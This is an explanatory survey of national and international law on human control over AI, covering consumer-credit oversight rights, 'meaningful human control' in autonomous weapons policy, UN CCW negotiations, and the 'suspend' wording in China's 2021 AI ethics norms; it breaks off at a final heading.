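# Human control and the right to terminate AI systems in national law and policy

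## What a legal requirement of human control consists of

A legal requirement of human control is a rule that people must be able to refuse, leave, overrule or stop an automated system, or must make its decisions themselves. Such rules appear in consumer credit law, data protection, product safety and weapons policy, and more recently in bills on the emergency shutdown of the most capable AI models. Lawmakers use phrases such as "human oversight", "human intervention" and "meaningful human control", and the same phrase can mean quite different things. The survey chapter *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) reports that "meaningful human control", which comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, still has no universally accepted definition. A workable reading is control by a person who has the information, time, competence and power to change what a system does.

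### One loan application, five powers

A bank might use software to score consumer loan applicants on their income, debts and payment history, and refuse anyone who scores below a cutoff. It might also have a chatbot on its website that explains its products. Someone who asks for human control over this arrangement could mean any of five things.

California is introducing a right to refuse automated assessment. From 2027, businesses that use automated technology for "significant decisions" about consumers must offer an opt-out, according to Skadden's *California Finalizes CPPA Regulations* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* lists lending among these decisions. However, a business may be able to avoid offering the opt-out if it lets consumers appeal to a qualified human reviewer, according to the National Law Review. Software may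 therefore still assess a loan applicant who objects to it, with a person reviewing the decision only on appeal.

The loan applicant may also want to exit her conversation with the chatbot. Exit means that a user ends her own interaction with a system while it keeps running for everyone else. She can always close the browser, so a legal power of exit is useful mainly when it lets her reach a person. Under the EU's directive on financial services sold at a distance (Council of the EU, 2023), consumers dealing with a seller's online tools can obtain human intervention before they sign and, in justified cases, afterwards. Ireland wrote this rule into national law in 2026 as a right to speak to a person instead of an AI chatbot, as Mason Hayes & Curran's *New rights for financial services consumers introduced* (2026) describes. The loan applicant may not benefit, because the provision does not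 apply where another EU law has its own rules on explaining a product to customers, and consumer credit has such rules.

Suppose the software has refused the applicant a loan, and a loan officer thinks it mistook parental leave for unemployment. Overriding the software means disregarding or reversing one output while the system keeps running. Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires that an overseer be able to do this (European Commission, *Article 14*). The applicant can also request a review herself, though she has no right to a different decision. Under the EU's Consumer Credit Directive (Council of the EU, 2023), a consumer whose credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data can demand a clear explanation that includes the logic of the processing, a chance to give her own view, and a review of the assessment and the decision.

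Final decision power differs from override in what happens when nobody acts. If a bank's system proposes two hundred refusals and the officer opens none of the files, the refusals take effect if she only has a power of override, but not if she must take the final decision. To count as really taking part under California's rules, a reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output along with other relevant information, and must have authority to make or change the decision, according to Bass, Berry & Sims' *Navigating the CPPA’s New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making*. A clerk who may only press "confirm" does not meet this test because she cannot change the decision.

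Finally, the bank may discover that since Tuesday's update the software has been misreading every application from one district. Reversing refusals one at a time would not fix the fault, so somebody has to suspend the system or terminate it for good. Article 14 treats this separately from override and calls for a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state, meaning a condition in which the halt itself does no harm. This is simple enough for loan software, since applications can wait in a queue for human officers, but harder for a car at speed. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, also distinguishes override from stopping the system. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) has one item on override buttons that operators can reach easily and another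 on "stop-the-line" authority, under which an operator who suspects a systemic fault can halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. The protection from reprisal matters because an employee who halts lending for an afternoon costs the bank money and may turn out to have been wrong.

China's 2021 ethics norms list powers of this kind in a single sentence. Most other states spread them across several laws, so an applicant in Europe has to look in at least three.

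### The people and systems involved

*Human oversight* is the legal duty to design and use a system so that people can watch it, understand it, overrule it and stop it. A person *in the loop* must approve each action before it takes effect, while a person *on the loop* watches the system and may intervene. For example, a loan officer who signs every refusal is in the loop, and a manager who monitors the day's refusals on a dashboard is on the loop.

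The *provider* develops a system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer* uses it in its own work. Here a software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A *high-risk system* is one used for a purpose, such as hiring, credit or policing, that brings extra legal duties. The label depends on the use, so a statistical technique that counts as high-risk when a bank uses it to assess credit may carry none of those duties when a shop uses it to predict which customers will want a catalogue.

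Newer laws use three more terms. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general AI models, and lawmakers usually define it by the computing power or money used to train it. An *open-weight model* is one whose developer has published its parameters. Anyone with enough hardware can run a copy, so the developer cannot switch off all the copies. An *AI agent* uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks without a person approving each step. If a bank's agent collects payslips, queries a credit register and sends the refusal letter, it is hard to say at which step a person could have made the decision.

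### Four questions, and what counts as force

Four questions apply to any text on human control: which of the five powers it covers, who holds that power, who has to make the power possible, and what legal force the requirement has. The holder may be the user, the affected person (who may never touch the system), the operator who works with it, the provider or the state. These are the answers for the loan system in December 2026.

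| Power | Rule | Who holds it | Who must make it possible | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | California privacy regulations | Applicant | Lender | Binding, but duties begin in 2027 and a human appeal can replace the opt-out |
| Exit | EU directive on distance selling of financial services | Buyer of a product that has no explanation rules of its own | Seller | Binding since 19 June 2026 |
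| Override, on the applicant's request | EU Consumer Credit Directive | Applicant, who can demand a review | Lender | Binding since 20 November 2026 |
| Override, by staff | EU AI Act, Article 14 | Bank employee who oversees the system | Provider and bank | Enacted; applies from 2 December 2027 |
| Final decision | California's test of human involvement | Lender's reviewer | Lender | A condition rather than a duty: the lender may automate and accept the extra obligations |
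| Stop | EU AI Act, Article 14 | Bank employee who oversees the system | Provider and bank | Enacted; applies from 2 December 2027 |

The dates for distance selling come from EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2673* (2023), those for consumer credit from the Maltese consumer authority MCCAA's *Distance Marketing of Financial Services Directive (EU) 2023/2673*, and those for the AI Act from the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. Older guides to the AI Act may be out of date. For example, Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series*, a useful comparison of these laws, still lists August 2026 as the start of the oversight duty for credit scoring, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed it (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). So for about a year, a refused applicant in the EU can insist on a human review,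 but the AI Act does not yet require her bank to have a working stop control.

Rules on human control differ in legal force. An *ethics norm* states what people ought to do and attaches no penalty. For example, the recommendations of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, are not legally binding, though governments that adhere to them accept that they are expected to do their best to follow them. A *technical standard* specifies how to build a system, such as how quickly a stop control must respond, and is voluntary until a law or contract refers to it. Unfinished standards can still delay a statute. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the AI Act's high-risk duties were postponed partly so that the standards could be ready first.

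A *procurement rule* applies only to those who want to sell to the state. For example, a city might decline to buy any benefits software that lacks a manual override. A *statute* binds everyone within its scope, as the Consumer Credit Directive does once each member state has put it into national law. An *emergency order* binds one addressee immediately. A financial supervisor might order a bank to switch off its scoring software by tonight, but only if a statute gave it the authority.

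The word "right" is a poor guide to what these texts require, because they differ in whether they assign a duty to a specific party. Under the OECD's principles, "mechanisms should be in place, as appropriate" so that people can override, repair or decommission a system that risks causing undue harm. The OECD calls on all "AI actors" to implement the principles according to their roles, which gives an applicant whom the software has misjudged no particular party to sue. Under the distance-selling directive, the seller must provide human contact and bears the burden of proving that it complied. A customer stuck with a chatbot that will not transfer them to a person therefore knows whom to complain about. Member states must also make fines available in coordinated EU enforcement.

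A duty on the provider differs from both. The company must build the stop control whether or not any customer asks for it, which protects people who do not know that software scored them. That group may be large. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper on human oversight, lists this ignorance as one source of the power imbalance between affected people and those who run the systems. But the applicant cannot use the control herself. Only the bank's staff can, and if they never do, she depends on a regulator noticing.

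### Why lawmakers want people in control

The most common reason for requiring human control is to correct errors, since software meets cases that its designers did not foresee. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare system that finds a mismatch between income records and the income a claimant has declared. Such a system should alert a person and, where necessary, hand over the case. Real-time oversight is the last chance to catch a mistake before it takes effect. It only helps if the person is in a position to correct the mistake, and the EDPS warns that merely including a human is unlikely to prevent wrongful outcomes. In 2020 the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the regulator applied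 the algorithm. Even with oversight, a system that needs frequent human correction should not go into use until its makers have fixed it, according to the EDPS's checklist.

A separate reason to require human control is that someone must be legally responsible when a decision does damage. Liu and Xu argue that courts and regulators have a clear framework for assigning blame when people can show that they met reasonable control obligations at the critical stage, and that accountability breaks down where people have given up control entirely. But the person in the loop can become a scapegoat. An officer who signs two hundred refusals a day takes the blame for all of them but controls very few, and the EDPS warns against using a human to deflect accountability for a system's decisions. Responsibility therefore justifies a human control rule only if the person who will take the blame also has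 the time and authority to change the result.

Dignity would remain a reason for human control even if the software made fewer mistakes than the officers, though the aim of correcting errors might well then justify less control. Someone who believes that people are owed a hearing from another person when others decide something important about them would still keep the hearing. The applicant's right to put her own view to the lender makes most sense as a protection of dignity, as does a power to refuse, which needs no evidence that the system is inaccurate. The weakness of this reason is that a courteous hearing that never changes an outcome seems to be only for show.

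Loss of control is another concern, and it has little to do with loans. Liu and Xu describe autonomous systems that act faster than people can react and make decisions people struggle to follow, which makes direct supervision impossible. Approving or reversing single outputs is then no longer practical, and people can only stop the system. Much of the law on weapons and frontier models responds to this concern. It is also the hardest to address, because the speed that makes a stop control necessary leaves people little time to use it.

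### How the idea entered general AI principles

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The G20 drew its own principles from it in June 2019, under which developers and users of AI should put in place safeguards, "such as capacity for human determination", that are appropriate to the context. The idea of human control was still limited at that stage, since the phrase concerns who makes decisions and has no evident bearing on switching a system off.

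In May 2024 the OECD changed the safeguard to "capacity for human agency and oversight" and explained that it should also address misuse and uses outside a system's intended purpose. Citing safety concerns, it also added the clause on overriding, repairing and safely decommissioning systems that risk undue harm or "exhibit undesired behaviour". The OECD thus added the power to stop a system five years after the power to decide, and placed it under safety rather than human rights. By then 47 jurisdictions had endorsed the principles, according to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation* (2024).

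All 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. It goes further than the OECD on final decisions. Where a decision is irreversible, hard to reverse or a matter of life and death, "final human determination should apply", and in health care people should always take the final decision on diagnosis and treatment. A refused consumer loan would rarely meet that threshold. People may cede control to a system in limited contexts, but the choice to do so remains theirs and they remain responsible. The Recommendation also says users should be able to tell whether they are dealing with a machine, decline the interaction and ask for a person. It extends oversight beyond the individual operator to "inclusive public oversight", so the state and the public could also hold the power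 of control.

The OECD presents the principles' non-binding form as an advantage because governments can adapt them to their own circumstances at a manageable pace. But each government then has to decide for itself who must build the override, who may use it and what happens to a company that leaves it out.

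## The phrase "meaningful human control" and its use in weapons policy

The phrase "meaningful human control" arose from an argument about British drones. In March 2013 a UK defence minister promised Parliament that the operation of weapons would "always be under human control". But a 2011 doctrine note from his own ministry had described it as "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, and accepted that this could be lawful. Article 36, a British campaign group that shares its name with the treaty article requiring states to check whether new weapons are lawful, pointed out the contradiction in *Killer Robots* (2013). It argued that a promise of human control meant little until the government explained what such control would consist of.

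The group listed three requirements for meaningful control over each individual attack. Operators and planners need information about the target area, the reason the system proposed a particular object, the aims of the mission and the likely effects. A person must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must also be accountable for the outcome. One attack may include several targets, but control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out a series of attacks that each require a new assessment of the target and its surroundings. Article 36 (2015) later stated that, at a minimum, control must be more than a person pressing a button on a computer's instruction.

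By 2014 "meaningful human control" was a central theme of the UN's talks on autonomous weapons, according to Liu and Xu. The phrase's vagueness probably helped, because a government could endorse it without giving up any weapon. British ministers could say their forces already had such control, while campaigners could read it as a ban on what the doctrine note described. The US government has criticised the phrase as subjective and ambiguous.

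Campaigners also used the phrase to define the weapons they wanted to ban. Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) describes fully autonomous weapons as those that would select and engage targets without meaningful human control. A ban defined this way is only as clear as the phrase itself. Article 36 acknowledged this problem at a UN session in 2025, when it called such terms an "overarching shorthand" that needs more specific obligations to give it substance, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*.

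### Attempts at a definition

Suppose a commander wants to destroy an enemy air-defence radar with a loitering munition, a drone that circles an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. She chooses the search area and launches the drone, which finds the radar by its signal and attacks without further approval. Whether she has meaningful human control over this strike depends on how the phrase is defined.

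A commander who cannot recall a weapon after launch probably still has meaningful human control under the definition in Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre's paper. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015) requires that operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon, that they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to be sure that the action is lawful, and that design, testing and training make control effective. A commander can meet all three requirements at the moment of launch. Horowitz and Scharre took existing weapons as their benchmark. Nobody can call back an artillery shell, so a definition that required control until impact would rule out much of what armies have used for a century.

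Heather Roff and Richard Moyes ask for more in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), a briefing paper for Article 36. They want predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely human judgement and action, the potential to intervene in time, and accountability. If the munition loses its radio link after launch, the commander can no longer intervene. The strike could still meet Horowitz and Scharre's conditions, but it is doubtful that it would meet Roff and Moyes's.

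The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof sees some merit in leaving "meaningful human control" imprecise, because a flexible standard can attract wide agreement and adapt to new technology. However, in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016), she argues that states should not interpret the phrase in ways that undermine existing humanitarian law, which protects civilians and limits how armies fight. For example, if manual steering made a munition miss more often and kill bystanders, a rule requiring it would defeat its own purpose. Campaigners may find this too modest. They wanted a new requirement because they thought existing law was not enough.

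The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the most developed account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They built on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. Liu and Xu explain that, in this theory, people are responsible for an action if it comes from a mechanism that responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this into two conditions for control over a machine, which they call tracking and tracing.

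*Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. The commander wants the radar destroyed because it threatens her aircraft, but she would not want the strike if the radar were beside a hospital. If the munition detects only radar signals, it will attack either way. Her reason for holding back does not affect the weapon, so tracking fails even though she authorised the launch. She could restore tracking by choosing an area with no hospital in it, or by using a munition that can recognise a hospital and break off.

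*Tracing* means that at least one person in the chain of design and use understands both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose a software update has widened the range of signals that the munition accepts, and the munition destroys a civilian harbour radar. The engineers did not know that anyone would use it near a port, and nobody told the commander about the update. Tracing fails because each of them knew only part of what mattered, and no one knew enough to be answerable for the result. If the commander had known about the update and launched anyway, the strike would be traceable to her, though it would still fail on tracking.

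On this account, human approval is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. An officer who approves every target without understanding the system may fail both conditions, while a weapon that nobody supervises could in principle meet them. People who think a machine should never decide to kill will reject the second result. The account is also hard to turn into law, because a weapons inspector can check whether a munition has an abort switch much more easily than whether it responds to a commander's reasons.

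### American, British and Chinese wording

The main US text on autonomy in weapons, the Pentagon's internal Directive 3000.09, avoids the word "control". The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Its central requirement is that weapons be designed to allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and it permits such weapons. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the US government explained that people can exercise judgment over the use of force by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, even if they don't control it manually. For the radar strike, the decision to launch might be enough.

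The directive is more specific about design and review. Developers must test weapons under realistic conditions. An autonomous weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area that the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or obtain further input from an operator. Its controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, show the system's status and offer clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use in the field. The review does not apply to certain supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it when the military need is urgent.

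This text may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The update should ensure the adoption of AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The government had not published a new version by late September, according to Tan's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Congress could also set its own limits. A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

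The British government once described working definitions of autonomous weapons and of "human control" as "an essential first step" for the UN talks. In *UK government*, Article 36 welcomed this as a change. The government's own policy, an annex to a 2022 paper on defence AI, instead uses the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement", and says that weapons that identify, select and attack targets without it are unacceptable. Under the annex, this involvement may mean supervising a system in real time or setting its operating limits beforehand. In UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons*, British campaigners credited the government with recognising that there is a line to draw, but complained that it gave too little detail. "Involvement" is arguably the weakest of the terms in use, since a person can be involved in a decision without being able to change it.

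China divides autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Its 2022 working paper for the UN talks gives unacceptable weapons five basic characteristics:

- They are lethal.
- They operate with no human intervention or control during the entire execution of a task.
- Nobody can terminate them once they have started.
- They kill indiscriminately, regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
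- They evolve, learning from their surroundings and expanding their capabilities beyond human expectations.

A weapon must meet all five criteria to fall under China's definition. If the loitering munition in the example has an abort function, a radio signal that makes it break off and crash in an empty field, then it can be terminated and falls outside the definition. This holds even if the operator has three seconds to react or is watching forty munitions at once. Without the abort function, the munition would still fall outside the definition because it attacks only radars and does not learn. Few armies would want a weapon that met all five criteria, and humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate attacks.

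China's standard for acceptable weapons is much stricter. They may be highly autonomous, but people must be able to suspend them at any time. Taken literally, this goes further than the US directive, which allows a weapon to finish its task without a continuous link to an operator. It also means that some weapons are neither acceptable nor unacceptable. For example, nobody can suspend a munition while an enemy is jamming its radio, so it fails the test for acceptable weapons, but it does not count as unacceptable if it is not indiscriminate and does not evolve.

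| Text | Power it describes | Who holds the power | Who must make it possible | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Judgment over the use of force, plus controls for switching functions off | Commanders and operators | Pentagon bodies that develop and buy the weapon | Binding within the Pentagon, which can revise it |
| UK annex of 2022 | Involvement that suits the context | A supervisor, or whoever sets the limits | Ministry of Defence | Policy statement |
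| China's 2022 working paper | Suspension at any time, for acceptable weapons | "Human beings" | Unspecified | Negotiating position |

### The UN weapons talks

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapons. In 2023 its members told a group of government experts to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The group works by consensus. Its Dutch chair circulated successive versions of a negotiating document known as the rolling text.

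The 18 December draft (CCW GGE, 2025) contained a clause on "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combined the American term, "judgement", with the campaigners' term, "control". According to Al-Monitor (2026), the clause was meant to ensure that weapons which select and attack targets without human intervention still comply with humanitarian law. By August 2026 it had become paragraph 36 of the draft, with four measures under it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, supported it. In a working paper, the ICRC (2026) also highlighted a ban on using these weapons where people cannot anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires, and a requirement that the weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Human Rights Watch, in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), urged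 states to adopt the draft as it stood or in a stronger form.

On the last day of the final session, US and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the draft behind closed doors, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). They removed the words "predictable" and "reliable", a provision on ethical considerations, and a requirement that people review targets identified by AI before an attack. That last requirement came closest to giving people the final decision on individual targets. Smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes, Tan reports.

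The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. Paragraph 25 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". This description is far broader than China's list, and it covers a munition with an abort function because the munition can complete an attack without anyone using that function. Paragraph 25 does not prohibit the weapons it describes, which may be why states with such different policies could accept it.

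In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari points out that earlier drafts covered only components functionally integrated with a weapon. The adopted wording requires only that they operate together. In a military network, one sensor may detect a target, another may confirm it and a third unit may fire, and the combination may change from one attack to the next. Under the broader wording, a sensor that is not itself a weapon might count as part of one, and states might have to review its legality. Sari still considers the report a significant diplomatic breakthrough. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch likewise judged that the text did not reflect all the progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. More than 70 states were ready to negotiate on the basis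 of the group's work.

Support is wider still in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Its resolutions on autonomous weapons are not binding, but they have passed by large majorities: 152 votes to 4 in December 2023, 166 to 3 in December 2024, and 164 to 6 in December 2025, when the United States joined the opponents. Russia and the United States hold that existing law is sufficient.

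The CCW's Review Conference in November 2026 was supposed to decide whether to begin treaty negotiations, as Brazil and six other countries had proposed. After a week of talks, states agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Any of the CCW's 128 parties can block a decision. Løvold, who writes for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that at around two in the morning on the last night the draft still read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, after Russian objections, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement",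 though she conceded that one could see the glass as half empty. No treaty yet explicitly requires human control of autonomous weapons, and the agreed process does not guarantee a binding one.

### Statements by the United States and China

When US President Biden and Chinese President Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. It was a political statement rather than a treaty, with no means of verification. It reserves only the launch decision for people and leaves open how far AI may shape that decision, for example by interpreting radar data and warning a president that missiles are on their way.

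In November 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. Catherine Thorbecke notes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that China's account referred more generally to keeping AI "always under human control". The 2026 commitment would cover far more decisions than the one from Lima, but it would require only human involvement, and without an agreed text neither government can hold the other to a particular meaning.

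### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company can also try to impose human control through its contracts. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, supplied the US military on terms that excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon insisted on being able to use the model for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a public statement on 26 February. He objected to fully autonomous weapons because he considered current models too unreliable to select and engage targets with no human in the loop. He did not oppose such weapons in principle and thought they might prove critical to national defence.

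Pentagon officials replied that they had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement, but said a supplier should not dictate how the military conducts lawful operations. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep a company out of military supply chains, and Anthropic sued.

Much of this dispute was about who holds the power to refuse. Directive 3000.09 leaves judgment to commanders and review to senior officials, and Anthropic wanted the provider to have a say as well. One argument for the company's position is that it knows its model's weaknesses better than the buyer does. Two arguments against it are that voters cannot remove a supplier as they can a government, and that an army cannot plan around a tool its maker may withhold. OpenAI, a competitor, reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time.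 According to the passage it published, the military may not use OpenAI's models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Since the directive's standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment", it is unclear when that condition would apply.

According to Nguyen and Horowitz in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the June 2026 memorandum requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology, and it makes the military chain of command, rather than outside regulators, accountable for AI.

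### Fast missiles and lost communications

Armed forces have practical objections to a rule that a person must approve every target, including that some attacks come too fast. An anti-ship missile that comes over the horizon 20 kilometres away at 700 metres a second arrives in under 30 seconds. If ten arrive together, an officer who had to approve each interception would have less than three seconds for each. Navies therefore let some defensive guns fire automatically. The British government acknowledged in 2013 that a few of its defensive systems could operate this way, but said that a person always sets the parameters (Parallel Parliament, *Lethal Autonomous Robotics*, 2013).

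A strict rule would also reward jamming, because an enemy who jams the radio link to a drone can prevent any approval from reaching it. The same jamming would defeat an abort function. The 2012 version of the US directive dealt with part of this problem. Under it, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform that lost contact could not select targets that an operator had not already chosen.

A common view is that people can control an autonomous weapon before using it, by limiting what it may attack, where and for how long. For example, a commander might restrict a munition to one model of military radar, in a five-kilometre square that scouts have just found empty of civilians, for twenty minutes. She would then know the situation in which she was using it, and the time limit would partly replace the ability to stop the weapon. If the limits were a whole province and two days, she could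 not know who would be near the radar when the munition found it. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has recommended limits on targets, area and duration, and has also recommended restricting such weapons to situations where civilians are not present.

Article 36 accepted part of this reasoning in its original paper, noting the argument that ship-mounted anti-missile systems are lawful because operators understand the sensors and control where and for how long the systems run. But a person sets some limits on every autonomous weapon, and the group considered that alone "clearly not sufficient". The British doctrine gave no guidance on how tight the limits had to be.

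Air defence also shows how limits set in advance can fail. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The system had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A rule that allowed attacks only on incoming missiles would not have saved the Tornado, because the software had classified it as one. The soldiers could have held their fire, but they had little time or information to question the classification, and people tend to accept a machine's output even when evidence contradicts it.

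## China's ethics norms and the rules that followed them

Under China's 2022 paper on weapons, an autonomous weapon is acceptable only if people can suspend it at any time. A Chinese state committee had already written almost the same requirement for AI in general in its *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence*, published on 25 September 2021. Article 3(4) covers people's power to make their own decisions, choose whether to accept an AI service, leave an interaction with AI and suspend an AI system. It ends by requiring that AI always remain under human control.

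The National New Generation AI Governance Specialist Committee, an expert body created under China's national AI development plan, wrote the norms. Under Article 2, they apply to people and organisations that manage, develop, supply or use AI. Managing includes making policy, regulations and technical standards, so the norms cover officials. Using includes consumption, so they also cover someone who orders a taxi through an app.

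The norms specify no method of enforcement and mention no punishments, according to the introductory note in *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Article 24 invites government departments, companies and universities to write their own more detailed norms, and Article 23 leaves interpretation to the committee. *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the norms as proposed but not yet enacted. That is misleading, because under Article 25 they took effect on the day of publication.

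### Article 3(4), clause by clause

Suppose a ride-hailing company in a Chinese city uses an AI system to match passengers with drivers. The passenger, the driver, the company's dispatch manager and the city's transport authority might each want some control over it.

The first clause gives people 充分自主决策权, which CSET translates as "fully autonomous decision-making rights" and AGORA as "full power for decision-making". The character 权 can mean either a right or a power. A driver with a right to decide can object when the system penalises him for turning down a fare, whereas a power to decide might belong only to the dispatch manager. The clause does not specify which decisions it covers, so it is weaker than a rule giving people the power to make the final decision, which China has adopted for some decisions in courts and hospitals.

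The norms also include the right to choose whether to accept a service that AI provides. Under Article 16, suppliers should tell users that a product contains AI, state what it can and cannot do, and give them a simple way to choose or leave the AI mode. Under Article 19, those who use AI should respect other parties' right not to use it. This could help the driver, since the company is the one using the system. But refusing is useful only if there is another way to get the service, and the norms call for alternatives "as necessary" in a passage about vulnerable and special groups. A passenger outside those groups who rejects automated dispatch may be left without a ride.

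The right to withdraw from an interaction applies "at any time", a phrase the drafters did not use for the right of refusal. Withdrawal is the least demanding of the powers, because a user who closes the app affects nobody else. According to a University of Cologne blog post, China has since included a version of this right in its rules on humanlike AI services, under which providers "must not employ means such as continued interaction to impede users' exit".

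Suspending the system, by contrast, affects everyone who depends on it. If the dispatch manager halts the system at rush hour, thousands of people have no ride home. Article 3(4) contains no exception for such cases and no provision for bringing the system to a safe state. Article 17 partly fills this gap. Under it, suppliers should prepare emergency mechanisms and plans for compensating losses, monitor their systems, and be ready to help "relevant parties" intervene in accordance with the law. Such intervention is the closest the norms come to a power to override the system, which Article 3(4) does not include unless its general clause on decisions covers it.

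The last clause requires that AI always be under human control. AGORA's translation reads "meaningful human control", but the Chinese has no word for "meaningful". English readers could easily think China had adopted the term from the weapons debate, along with the conditions attached to it there. The original sets no such standard. The closest provision is Article 22, under which people who use AI should learn the skills needed to operate it, maintain it and handle emergencies.

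### "Suspend" or "terminate"

CSET translates Article 3(4) as a right "to terminate AI system operations at any time", while AGORA translates it as a right to suspend them. Chinese has two verbs pronounced *zhōngzhǐ*: 中止 means to break off or suspend, and 终止 means to end or terminate. The committee chose 中止, as shown in 科技部's *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021), the science ministry's own publication of the norms.

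Chinese statutes use 中止 and 终止 differently. Under the Civil Code, a party to a contract may 中止 (suspend) its performance if it has evidence that the other side is failing financially, and must resume when the other side provides security. The Code uses 终止 when obligations cease to exist. The criminal law uses 中止 for an offender who abandons a crime partway through, with no expectation that the activity will resume, so "discontinue" is also a defensible translation. "Terminate" is the hardest to defend, because the drafters could have written 终止 but chose 中止.

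Someone can switch a suspended system back on, but the norms do not specify who may do so or what they must fix first. If the dispatch manager halts the system because it has been sending cars to the wrong district, her employer could restart it within the hour without having found the fault. The right to suspend a system also does not entitle anyone to have a dangerous one withdrawn permanently. The OECD's 2024 clause on decommissioning covers that case, at least for systems that risk undue harm.

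The weaker verb, "suspend", has the advantage that a mistake interrupts service for some hours, whereas a mistaken termination may destroy the whole system. People can therefore suspend a system on slight evidence, as a power exercisable "at any time" requires. A right to destroy any AI system at any moment would be extraordinary, and the committee probably did not mean to create one.

### Who the "humans" are

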